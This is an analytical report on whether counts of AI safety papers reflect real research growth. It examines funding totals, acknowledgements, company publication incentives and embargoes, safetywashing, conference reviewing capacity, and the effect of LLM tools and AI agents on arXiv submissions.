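The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026, its chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not increase much that year. Two months later, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* put the expected total for 2026 at about $1 billion. That total covers much more than technical research, so it isn't comparable with the $157 million for 2025.

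The British government's main programme is the Alignment Project. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Some of the money comes from companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In February 2026 the government expected a second round, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The institute has also given 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks (*Strengthening AI Resilience*).

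Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals in 2026 for technical work on understanding and controlling the risks of frontier AI. It offered up to $1 million, or $1–5 million for larger projects, over one to three years. With several other funders, it also funds research on risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents. The call for that research offers up to $300,000 or $1 million per project, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

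In the United States, the NSF invested $10.9 million in research on safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The NSF has since archived the call for that programme.

| Funder | Amount | Year or round |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $157 million, more than 200 grants | 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, all AI work | about $1 billion (expected) | 2026 |
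| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | over £27 million, more than 60 projects | First round |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million | Call issued in 2023 |

The amounts cannot be added together because some cover several years of research, one is a forecast, and joint programmes can appear in more than one funder's accounts.

*AI safety funder bulletin* has a wider list with rough estimates for each funder. The nine funders with entries for both years total about $540 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of the 2026 figures are little more than guesses. The $350 million estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, is double the increase in its published total over the first half of the year. The bulletin also counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and it includes policy work and other activities that produce few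 research papers.

Even if these totals are accurate, the number of papers may not triple. A funder may pay for salaries that another source used to cover, support work that never becomes a paper, or spend the money on a few expensive experiments. The bulletin's estimate for Schmidt Sciences in 2025 is $10 million for 27 grants, or about $370,000 per grant. How many papers a grant of that size produces depends on whether it pays for computing, existing staff or new researchers.

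### What an acknowledgement shows

The tracker found 120 safety papers that credit Open Philanthropy, about 5% of those searched. The next philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. These counts don't show how many papers would not have been written without the funding.

In Jacob and Lefgren's study, the typical NIH grant holder published about 15 papers in five years, of which they estimated that only one was due to the grant. If all 15 papers acknowledged the NIH, counting acknowledgements would exaggerate the grant's effect 15-fold. The exaggeration could be smaller in AI safety, where alternative funding is scarcer. Papers also often acknowledge several funders, so adding up each funder's papers would count some papers more than once.

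Acknowledgements can also understate a funder's influence. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the NSF's safe AI programme to pass on as grants, and researchers with those grants might thank only the NSF. A former MATS fellow who publishes from a university years later may not mention MATS or the foundation that funded it. Searches for only the name Open Philanthropy will miss papers that credit it as Coefficient Giving.

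A funder could estimate how many papers its grants caused by comparing the later safety papers of successful applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. It would need to follow both groups for at least five years, record who joined or left the field, and include papers by the people they hired. Coefficient Giving's roughly 200 technical grants in 2025 might be enough to detect a large effect, but an increase as small as 7% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

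## Commercial incentives to publish or withhold safety research

Grant-funded researchers usually want to publish what they find. A company that pays for safety research also has to decide whether releasing the results is good for business. If its staff complete $R$ pieces of safety research in a year and the company publishes a fraction $q$ of them as papers, the annual count is

$$P = qR$$

Outsiders can observe only $P$. A 30% fall in papers could mean 30% less research under the same publication policy, or the same amount of research with $q$ cut from 50% to 35%. It could even mean 40% more research with $q$ halved, since 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Commercial incentives affect both $R$ and $q$, but some should leave a recognisable pattern in the topics or timing of papers.

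### Reasons to publish

Some safety methods also improve products. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer. Jailbreak defences stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, which protects the company from embarrassing outputs. Companies would do this research even if nobody wrote papers about it, so writing a paper takes little extra work. This incentive should concentrate company papers on topics with a direct use in products. It mainly raises $R$, because companies also have reason to hide valuable methods from rivals.

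The need to recruit researchers gives companies a reason to publish. American technology firms hired many university researchers in the mid-2010s and let them continue to publish, according to The Logic. Researchers who care about their scientific standing may refuse a job that doesn't let them publish. If recruitment affects what companies publish, we would expect them to publish even on topics with little commercial value, and their staff to write often with outside researchers.

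Companies can also publish safety research to show that they take safety seriously. If so, safety should make up a larger share of their papers than of universities' papers, and they should rarely publish results that make their own models look bad.

Customers and regulators want evidence about a particular product, which a general research paper seldom provides. Companies meet this demand with system cards or model cards, which describe a model's tests and limitations. The demand should therefore produce a card with each new model but few additional papers.

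### Reasons to withhold

Publishing research shows rivals what works, so companies that want to protect trade secrets should hold back their most valuable methods. Papers on general capabilities should therefore become scarce before papers on safety do. Secrecy should also have increased after ChatGPT showed how much the research was worth. Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company You.com, told The Logic that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time".

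The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to avoid some research topics. A paper showing that a product harms its users could become evidence against the company that published it. Companies are therefore likely to publish less than universities about harm from products already in use.

Security matters most for research on attacks and dangerous capabilities, because a detailed paper can help an attacker. Papers on these topics are therefore likely to be few, delayed and missing details. Companies can instead share such information privately, which leaves it out of paper counts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies exchanging information through an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect rivals who copy their models by collecting outputs.

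Trade secrets, legal exposure and security mostly lower $q$, but moving staff to products lowers $R$. Such moves should reduce papers on every topic those people worked on, including harmless ones. The fall would be delayed because papers already under review would still appear.

### A corpus of company and university papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

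Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, where the team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the team also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They included research blog posts but left out system cards, product promotions and posts that only repeated a paper.

Strauss and colleagues defined safety and reliability research broadly, as technical and policy work on reducing or identifying harm from AI or making models more reliable, before or after release. A keyword search roughly halved the corpus, and a language model then filtered out most of the remaining papers. A model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories. Strauss and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these labels and give inconsistent accounts of which OpenAI model produced them.

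| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 6,899 | 2,540 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| Safety share | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability papers, adjusted | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share, adjusted | 12.2% | 16.7% |

The adjusted rows divide each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper.

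The unadjusted totals in the first row are calculated because the paper's own table is mislabelled. Its "All Generative AI" row lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, or 8,261 in total, but Strauss and colleagues report a corpus of 9,439. The difference is 1,178, which is the number of safety papers, so the row must exclude them.

Safety makes up a somewhat larger share of the companies' output than of the universities', which is consistent with the reputation incentive. The method may explain part of the gap, though, because the corpus includes blog posts from two companies with large safety programmes but no equivalent source for universities.

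### Testing and alignment before release

Company safety papers concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and Strauss and colleagues found that both areas had grown quickly. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives push companies towards research on models before release and away from research on the harm that products cause in use.

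Strauss and colleagues' categories exaggerate this pattern. Their "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" category includes some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, which is also a problem in released products. They also asked two language models what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems in use. The answers ranged from about 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified. The split was about the same for companies and universities, so commercial incentives don't easily explain it.

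They also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords about eight areas of risk. The rates in the next table are calculated from their counts, which they adjusted for authorship.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
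| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behavioural effects | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Strauss and colleagues report totals of 217 university papers (6% of university output) and 67 company papers (4% of company output). The rows in their table add up to 220 and 70, perhaps because some papers match two areas. Their text counts 57 medical papers from universities, but the table lists 53. These differences are too small to change the result.

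The low totals are less informative than they seem because they depend on the choice of keywords. The medical keywords are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would miss a paper on diagnosing patients that uses none of them. The search also picks up papers that aren't about safety. Only 26% of the medical papers were about safety, compared with 94% of those on copyright. Comparisons between companies and universities are more reliable, because the same search covered both groups.

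Companies published relatively little on medicine, misinformation and finance, which is consistent with legal exposure discouraging publication. But universities have medical and business schools that study these subjects, so the gap would probably exist anyway. Companies and universities published at similar rates on behavioural effects such as persuasion and sycophancy, where we would also expect a gap if legal exposure discouraged publication.

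Research on accuracy is the clearest exception. Companies published on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors at twice the rate of universities, even though these failures can also lead to lawsuits. More accurate answers make a better product, and that incentive may have outweighed the legal risk.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' interest in alignment both to commercial incentives and to a belief that the main danger comes from the model itself, which they trace to research on existential risk. Either would lead to many alignment papers, but the high rate for accuracy favours the commercial explanation, because hallucinations matter to customers and are not central to existential risk. This evidence is weak, though, because there are only 24 company papers.

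The product incentive is a weaker explanation for the lack of research on content filters. Only four papers in the whole database covered moderation and filtering, although companies rely on these systems to keep products safe. Companies may keep this work secret because a detailed description would help rivals copy a filter and attackers evade it.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI products, with legal protection for the companies that share it. This would also test whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies from publishing on deployed systems. If it does, they should publish more papers of their own on the subject once they have protection.

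### Company totals

ETO lists the companies with the most English-language AI safety articles under its broad definition. Each article counts in full for every company with an author on it.

| Company | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 77.9 |
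| Meta | 124 | 70.5 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | 59.6 |

Nvidia and Baidu complete the top ten, with 83 and 76 articles. Together the ten companies account for at most about 3% of AI safety articles worldwide (calculated from ETO's totals), although the true percentage is somewhat higher than this calculation shows because some affiliations are missing. Six universities and research institutes each published more than Google.

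Bosch is in ETO's top ten, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The broad definition includes reliability research on all kinds of AI systems, which Bosch has good reason to do as a maker of car parts and industrial equipment.

The AI Safety Research Tracker, which defines safety research narrowly, gives very different results. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies appear on at most about 10% of the safety papers searched. Outsiders led most of Google DeepMind's papers, which supports the prediction that companies let their staff work with outsiders. But Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the five companies and six universities they studied, so many of the outside partners may be elsewhere.

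Company papers also attract more attention. In Strauss and colleagues' corpus, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. The true gap is larger, because the corpus lacks citation data for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, nearly three-quarters as many as all the OpenAI papers in the corpus combined.

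High citation counts are consistent with the recruitment and reputation incentives, since a famous paper helps more with both than an obscure one. They are also consistent with strict internal review, since a company that blocks its weaker papers raises the average quality of what it publishes while publishing less.

### Limits on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former research scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff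 members that a paper was worth publishing.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, which fits the reputation incentive. DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company acting only on rivalry would have published that research, so fear of retaliation or concern about security may have played a part.

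DeepMind defended the new rules, saying they help researchers by giving them clarity early on, according to *Shifting Tides*, a post on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us. The rules could do this and still reduce the number of papers published.

Unlike a ban, an embargo only delays papers, but it can still distort annual counts. If a company that steadily publishes 100 papers a year starts delaying all of them by six months on 1 January, it publishes 50 that year and 100 the next. The count halves and then doubles, although the amount of research has not changed. If output is growing, every later count is also lower than it would have been. With output doubling every year, a six-month delay lowers each later annual count by 29% ($1 - 2^{-0.5}$) but does not change the growth rate. DeepMind's reported embargo covers only strategic papers, so its effect would be smaller.

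Meta's research division FAIR also introduced stricter internal review before release, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, which cites a report based on six people familiar with the matter. Some employees felt the change limited their scientific freedom, and LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, considered stepping down.

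The main dispute at OpenAI has been over economic research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports claims that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. OpenAI replied that its economic research covers disruption as well as benefits. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. Much of this work would not count as safety research under the narrow definition, so withholding it would barely affect the tracker's numbers.

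The evidence from 2026 is mostly about staff and contracts. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reported in July that Google had reassigned most of the original authors behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, within the past year. In August, a person quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Google generally responds to poor performance with a huge reorganisation that reallocates computing power and priorities. Neither article shows safety researchers moving to products, but both describe the kind of reallocation that would lower $R$.

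Contracts can restrict what staff say after they leave. Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had signed a clause that barred them for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. After staff protested, a Google executive told them on 30 October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts but did not change existing ones. A former employee might still hesitate to publish a paper about flaws in Google's models, though nobody has identified a safety paper that the clause prevented.

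These reports describe a few companies. A wider analysis, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), found that the share of industry-funded papers had fallen 14% since 2020. If that is a relative fall, the number of industry-funded papers could still have grown, because the tracker's three conferences accepted 3.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. A share 14% smaller would still mean 2.9 times as many industry-funded papers.

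Younger companies publish very little. (Roughly) Daily quotes a report on a July preprint about AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and the unicorns together accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. The number of AI companies can therefore grow without much growth in papers.

### Web reports and system cards

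The tracker's count excludes blog posts and system cards, and databases of scholarly articles can miss company websites altogether. Strauss and colleagues counted 62 Anthropic papers, adjusted for authorship, but would have found none if they had relied on OpenAlex alone.

The format in which a company reports its results can change a count of papers. A company that tests a model for ten dangers may add ten to the count by writing a paper on each, but adds nothing if it puts the same results in one system card. A shift from papers to system cards would look like a decline in research even if companies did the same amount of work.

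System cards are also an incomplete record. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. By this account, Google had done safety work that outsiders could not yet count. OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the model.

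Pressure from regulators and customers has not reliably made AI companies open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the third edition of an index that rates how much companies disclose about their models, and concludes that the industry is withholding key information.

### Relabelling other work as safety research

Incentives can also encourage authors to relabel ordinary work as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the title term to this practice when the techniques improve safety no more than they improve a model's other properties. They worried that a company could train a larger model and advertise the resulting gains as progress on safety.

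They tested this by checking whether safety scores follow general ability. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation among chat models and gave each model a capabilities score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

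Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capabilities, and scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment measures were about as closely tied to general ability as capability tests are. Correlations with the amount of computing used in training were similar.

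A high correlation doesn't show that an alignment method is useless for safety. Companies that train larger models may also spend more on alignment, which would raise both scores. Defenders of alignment research also argue that a model can keep its abilities in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues reply that if this danger persists as models improve, the standard alignment benchmarks fail to measure it.

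*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) later widened the criticism of benchmarks. It reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings. It recommends established risk management principles, better probabilistic measures and a clearer link between what a benchmark measures and real-world harm. Neither paper estimates how many safety papers are relabelled capabilities research.

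Relabelled alignment training can't explain most of the growth in the tracker's counts. The tracker lists 457 papers on alignment training, the topic most open to this criticism. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025, which is impossible, the other 287 papers from that year would still be 32 times the nine published in 2019. However, authors could relabel work on other topics too.

In Silva and Oduro's conference data, the share of papers that passed the first screening but failed the stricter second stage barely changed. That share should have grown if authors were increasingly adding superficial mentions of safety, so this is evidence against a surge in careless relabelling. However, an author who rewrites the whole abstract around safety could pass both stages.

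A more direct test would be to remove the sentences about motivation from each abstract and classify the papers again using only their methods and results. If this reduced the number of safety papers by a similar percentage for every year, relabelling would have little effect on measured growth. A much larger reduction for recent years would suggest that some of the growth came from describing familiar work as safety research.

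### Why fewer papers need not mean less research

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public output of generative AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have chosen to publish less, which would lower $q$, and that its shift towards products probably contributed, which would lower $R$. These two effects can't be separated using the count alone.

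A third possibility is that incomplete records for the latest year lowered the counts for both companies and universities. In the same data, output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial product like Gemini to protect. Yearly counts for each company from the tracker would avoid this problem, because the tracker's conference lists are complete.

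Better counts of papers would still miss unpublished research. Separating $q$ from $R$ would require a company to disclose how many safety papers its staff submitted for internal review each year, how many it approved and how long approval took. Even these figures would leave out projects that researchers never wrote up because they expected a refusal.

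## Conference capacity, preprint rules and AI-assisted writing

Most counts of AI safety papers include only work accepted by a conference or posted to a preprint server. Conferences rely on reviewers to assess submissions, and arXiv relies on moderators to screen them. AI tools now make papers quicker to write, which strains both groups and makes it harder to tell how much of the recent growth in papers reflects additional research.

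### Submissions and acceptances

If a conference receives $S$ submissions, a share $s$ of them are about AI safety, and reviewers accept a fraction $a$ of the safety submissions, the number of accepted safety papers is

$$P = S\,s\,a$$

The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The chairs describe this rate as on par with previous years. As long as the rate holds steady, the number of accepted papers grows as fast as the number of submissions.

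Lists of accepted papers don't reveal $s$ or $a$. If NeurIPS had accepted 30% of its safety submissions, a safety share of 6.1% among accepted papers would mean that only 5.0% of submissions were about safety. Some of the rise in safety's share could therefore come from reviewers' growing interest in the subject.

Different sources may also calculate acceptance rates from different submission totals. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* counts withdrawn papers and desk rejections (papers that organisers turn down without a full review) as submissions, which lowers the rate. Submission totals can also include the same paper several times. If reviewers accepted a quarter of papers at random and authors resubmitted each rejected paper up to twice, 100 papers would produce 231 submissions and 58 acceptances.

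Whatever limits the organisers of ICLR and ICML faced, these did not prevent the 70% rise in accepted papers in 2026.

### When reviewing becomes a ceiling

Suppose a conference has $R$ reviewers, each reviewer can assess $\ell$ papers, and each paper needs $r$ reviews. The largest number of submissions it can handle is

$$S_{\max} = \frac{R\,\ell}{r}$$

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 28,000 reviews of the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, or 3.9 per paper. At that ratio, NeurIPS would have needed about 83,000 reviews in 2025, or almost 17,000 reviewers if each took five papers.

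The timetable limits how much each reviewer can do. The 2025 chairs said another round of author replies would have added weeks and derailed conference planning. For 2026, NeurIPS set a submission deadline of 6 May and promised decisions by 24 September, leaving 20 weeks for the whole process.

Recruiting reviewers can be difficult even for a small programme. To choose its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 reviewers and recruited 353. They assessed 454 valid proposals, each needing at least two reviewers. The organisers barred anyone from appearing on more than two proposals. They accepted 102 proposals, and acceptance rates differed across the three venues partly because the venues had different numbers of rooms.

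NeurIPS has a reciprocal reviewing policy for its main track. Under such policies, authors who submit papers also review other people's, so reviewing capacity can grow with submissions. If every submission brought one reviewer who could assess four papers, and each paper needed four reviews, capacity would always match demand. Meeting demand becomes harder when the same authors submit more papers or work in smaller teams, because each paper then brings fewer potential reviewers.

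A conference that runs short of reviewers can reject more papers without review, ask for fewer reviews per paper or limit submissions. If NeurIPS held acceptances at 5,290 while submissions doubled, its acceptance rate would fall to 12.3%. Even with acceptances fixed, the number of accepted safety papers would grow 40% a year if safety's share of them grew 40% a year.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that submissions can grow faster than human reviewing capacity, which creates pressure to automate reviews. Contaldi (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews at a major machine learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI. Automated reviews could remove the limit on how many papers conferences can accept, but acceptance would be weaker evidence of quality if the reviews were worse.

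### Do AI writing tools raise output?

Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure how much more researchers publish once they use large language models (LLMs) to draft papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). Their detector compared the words in each abstract with those in pre-ChatGPT abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts. They treated an author as an LLM adopter from the month the detector first flagged one of the author's abstracts.

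Researchers who adopted LLMs increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar researchers who had not. The increase on arXiv was 43.0% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This difference is consistent with LLMs mainly helping people who find writing in English difficult.

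Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the dating of adoption can produce such increases even if LLMs have no effect. If a detector flags each paper with probability $p$, its chance of flagging at least one of $n$ papers in a month is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This probability rises with $n$, so authors tend to "adopt" LLMs in unusually productive months. The month before adoption tends to be unusually unproductive, because by definition it contains no flagged papers, and an author with few or no papers that month is less likely to be flagged. Later months can include flagged papers, so output appears to rise from an artificially low level to its normal one.

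If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the expected output in the month before adoption is $\mu(1-p)$, and in the months after adoption it is $\mu$. The spurious increase is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-p}-1$$

With an average of one paper a month and a 25% chance of a flag, expected output rises from 0.75 papers a month to 1, an increase of 33%. A flagging probability of just under 27% would be enough to produce the whole 36.2% increase on arXiv.

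Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output did not depend on LLMs and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When adoption was dated from its first detection, a standard test found a positive effect after adoption in 99.8% of cases. With random adoption dates, the test found one in only 4.9% of cases, about the false-positive rate expected at the 5% level.

They also repeated the original analysis on real arXiv papers and then tried rules with no information about LLM use. The increases in the last column are calculated from their coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale.

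| What set the adoption date | Average coefficient | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
| LLM detector, as in the original study | 0.36 | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| LLM detector on papers from before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

Kusumegi and colleagues had acknowledged that their study did not establish causation and that adoption dates might depend on productivity. The comment shows that this problem is large enough to produce the entire measured effect. It doesn't show that LLMs leave output unchanged, and Renault and colleagues don't claim that it does.

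Even a sound estimate from this study might not apply to AI safety. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI categories, which would contain most AI safety preprints, so that the boom in AI research would not distort their results.

Their finding about quality does not depend on adoption dates. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to get through peer review if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Review scores at ICLR in 2024 showed the same pattern. Polished prose had become a poor guide to quality, which makes it harder to screen a larger number of submissions.

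### A break in arXiv submissions

Contaldi took a different approach in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, which uses submission counts instead of LLM detectors. He looked for changes in growth and then compared their dates with the release of AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. His model is a segmented growth curve with adjustments for the calendar:

$$\ln N(t) = a + bt + \sum_j c_j\,\max(0,\,t-\tau_j) + s_{\text{month}} + w\ln\frac{W(t)}{\bar W} + \varepsilon(t)$$

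$N(t)$ is the number of submissions in a month, and $b$ is the initial growth constant. The growth constant changes by $c_j$ at each break $\tau_j$. The term $s_{\text{month}}$ accounts for the time of year. The next term adjusts for the number of weekdays in the month, $W$, relative to the average, $\bar W$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Contaldi fitted the model to data from January 2010 onwards, with two breaks fixed in April 2020 and April 2021 to allow for the pandemic.

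He then searched for later breaks. The best fit had one in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another between December 2025 and February 2026. Adding the second break improved the Bayesian information criterion by 41 points, or by 25 after a correction for similar errors in neighbouring months. The first break could be a recovery from the pandemic slump, but the second remained when he left out September 2026, the record month.

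Total submissions from January to September rose 16.6% in 2025 and 30.0% in 2026. From 1997 to 2022, annual growth averaged 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points. To see which fields accounted for the increase, Contaldi fitted a trend to each field's submissions from January 2022 to November 2025 and measured how far submissions exceeded it over the next ten months.

| arXiv papers | Trend growth per year | Average gap from trend, Dec 2025–Sep 2026 | Growth, Jan–Sep 2025 | Growth, Jan–Sep 2026 |
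|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computer science listing | 8.1% | +17.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | +26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | +8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Computer science | 24.2% | +5.5% | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 17.7% | +5.5% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 46.6% | −4.9% | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| Language (cs.CL) | 44.1% | −21.0% | 21.0% | 19.2% |

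The mathematics and astrophysics rows exclude papers also listed under computer science. From 2022 to 2025, papers without a computer science listing grew at about arXiv's historical rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields. The growth of AI research explains arXiv's acceleration in those years. In 2026, growth in the other fields sped up sharply, while cs.AI and cs.CL showed no new break in trend.

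Contaldi links the 2026 break to AI agents because it came two to four months after a group of agent releases and was largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. For example, in particle physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%.

A weakness of this explanation is that mathematics had the largest surge, even though mathematicians in the one available survey used a popular AI coding agent less than researchers in other fields did. Contaldi suggests that the size of the surge depends on how well the tools perform a field's central task, not on how many people use one product. He also accepts that some other change in the more formal fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern.

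### Who wrote the extra papers

Mathematics submissions without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi split this growth into the same three parts as the author identity, attributing 67% to more authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The percentages are shares of growth on a logarithmic scale, where the three parts add up exactly.

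Very productive authors made a smaller contribution. The number with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53, but a larger sample will contain more such authors by chance. Random samples of papers from 2026, each the same size as the 2025 set, contained an average of only 8 such authors.

From January to September 2026, the number of single-author papers on arXiv rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics compared with the same months of 2025. In quantitative biology it rose by 44%, while the field's total output fell by 3.4%. AI agents may be doing work that a student or colleague would once have done, but arXiv's records don't show how authors divided the work or how senior they were.

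In Contaldi's mathematics data, the number of distinct authors per paper fell from 2.10 in September 2025 to 1.65 a year later (calculated from his totals), so each paper came with 21% fewer potential reviewers. Reciprocal reviewing would work less well if the same happened in AI research.

### What this means for AI safety counts

Most AI safety preprints would fall under cs.AI, cs.LG or cs.CL, so the 17% excess outside computer science is weak evidence about them. Growth barely changed in cs.AI and cs.CL, and the evidence for a modest acceleration in cs.LG is weak. Contaldi places the cs.LG break in June 2026, the last month his search allowed.

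The 21% deficit in cs.CL assumes that growth would have continued at its average rate of 44% a year. Growth had already slowed from early 2024, so the deficit is less striking than it looks. The near-identical growth in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence that agents did not cause a surge.

A lack of sudden change doesn't rule out a gradual effect. Contaldi cites earlier estimates that LLM-written text spread fastest in computer science abstracts and slowest in mathematics. If AI researchers adopted each new tool early and steadily, his baseline trend would already include the extra papers. Computer science as a whole also grew faster in 2026, as did Chen and colleagues' count of papers whose main subject is computer science.

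Measured growth also depends on how papers are assigned to categories. The Insider reports that cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years, while Contaldi's yearly growth rates imply that it doubled. Contaldi compared nine-month totals and counted every paper listed in cs.AI, including those with a different main category. A single-month count of papers with cs.AI as their main category could grow much faster if authors increasingly chose it over other main categories. An AI safety count limited to those papers would then overstate the field's growth.

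AI writing tools probably don't explain why safety's share of conference papers rose 2.7-fold in 2024. Tools available to everyone in machine learning would increase safety papers and total papers by the same proportion, leaving the share unchanged. To explain the rise, the tools would have had to help safety researchers far more than other machine learning researchers.

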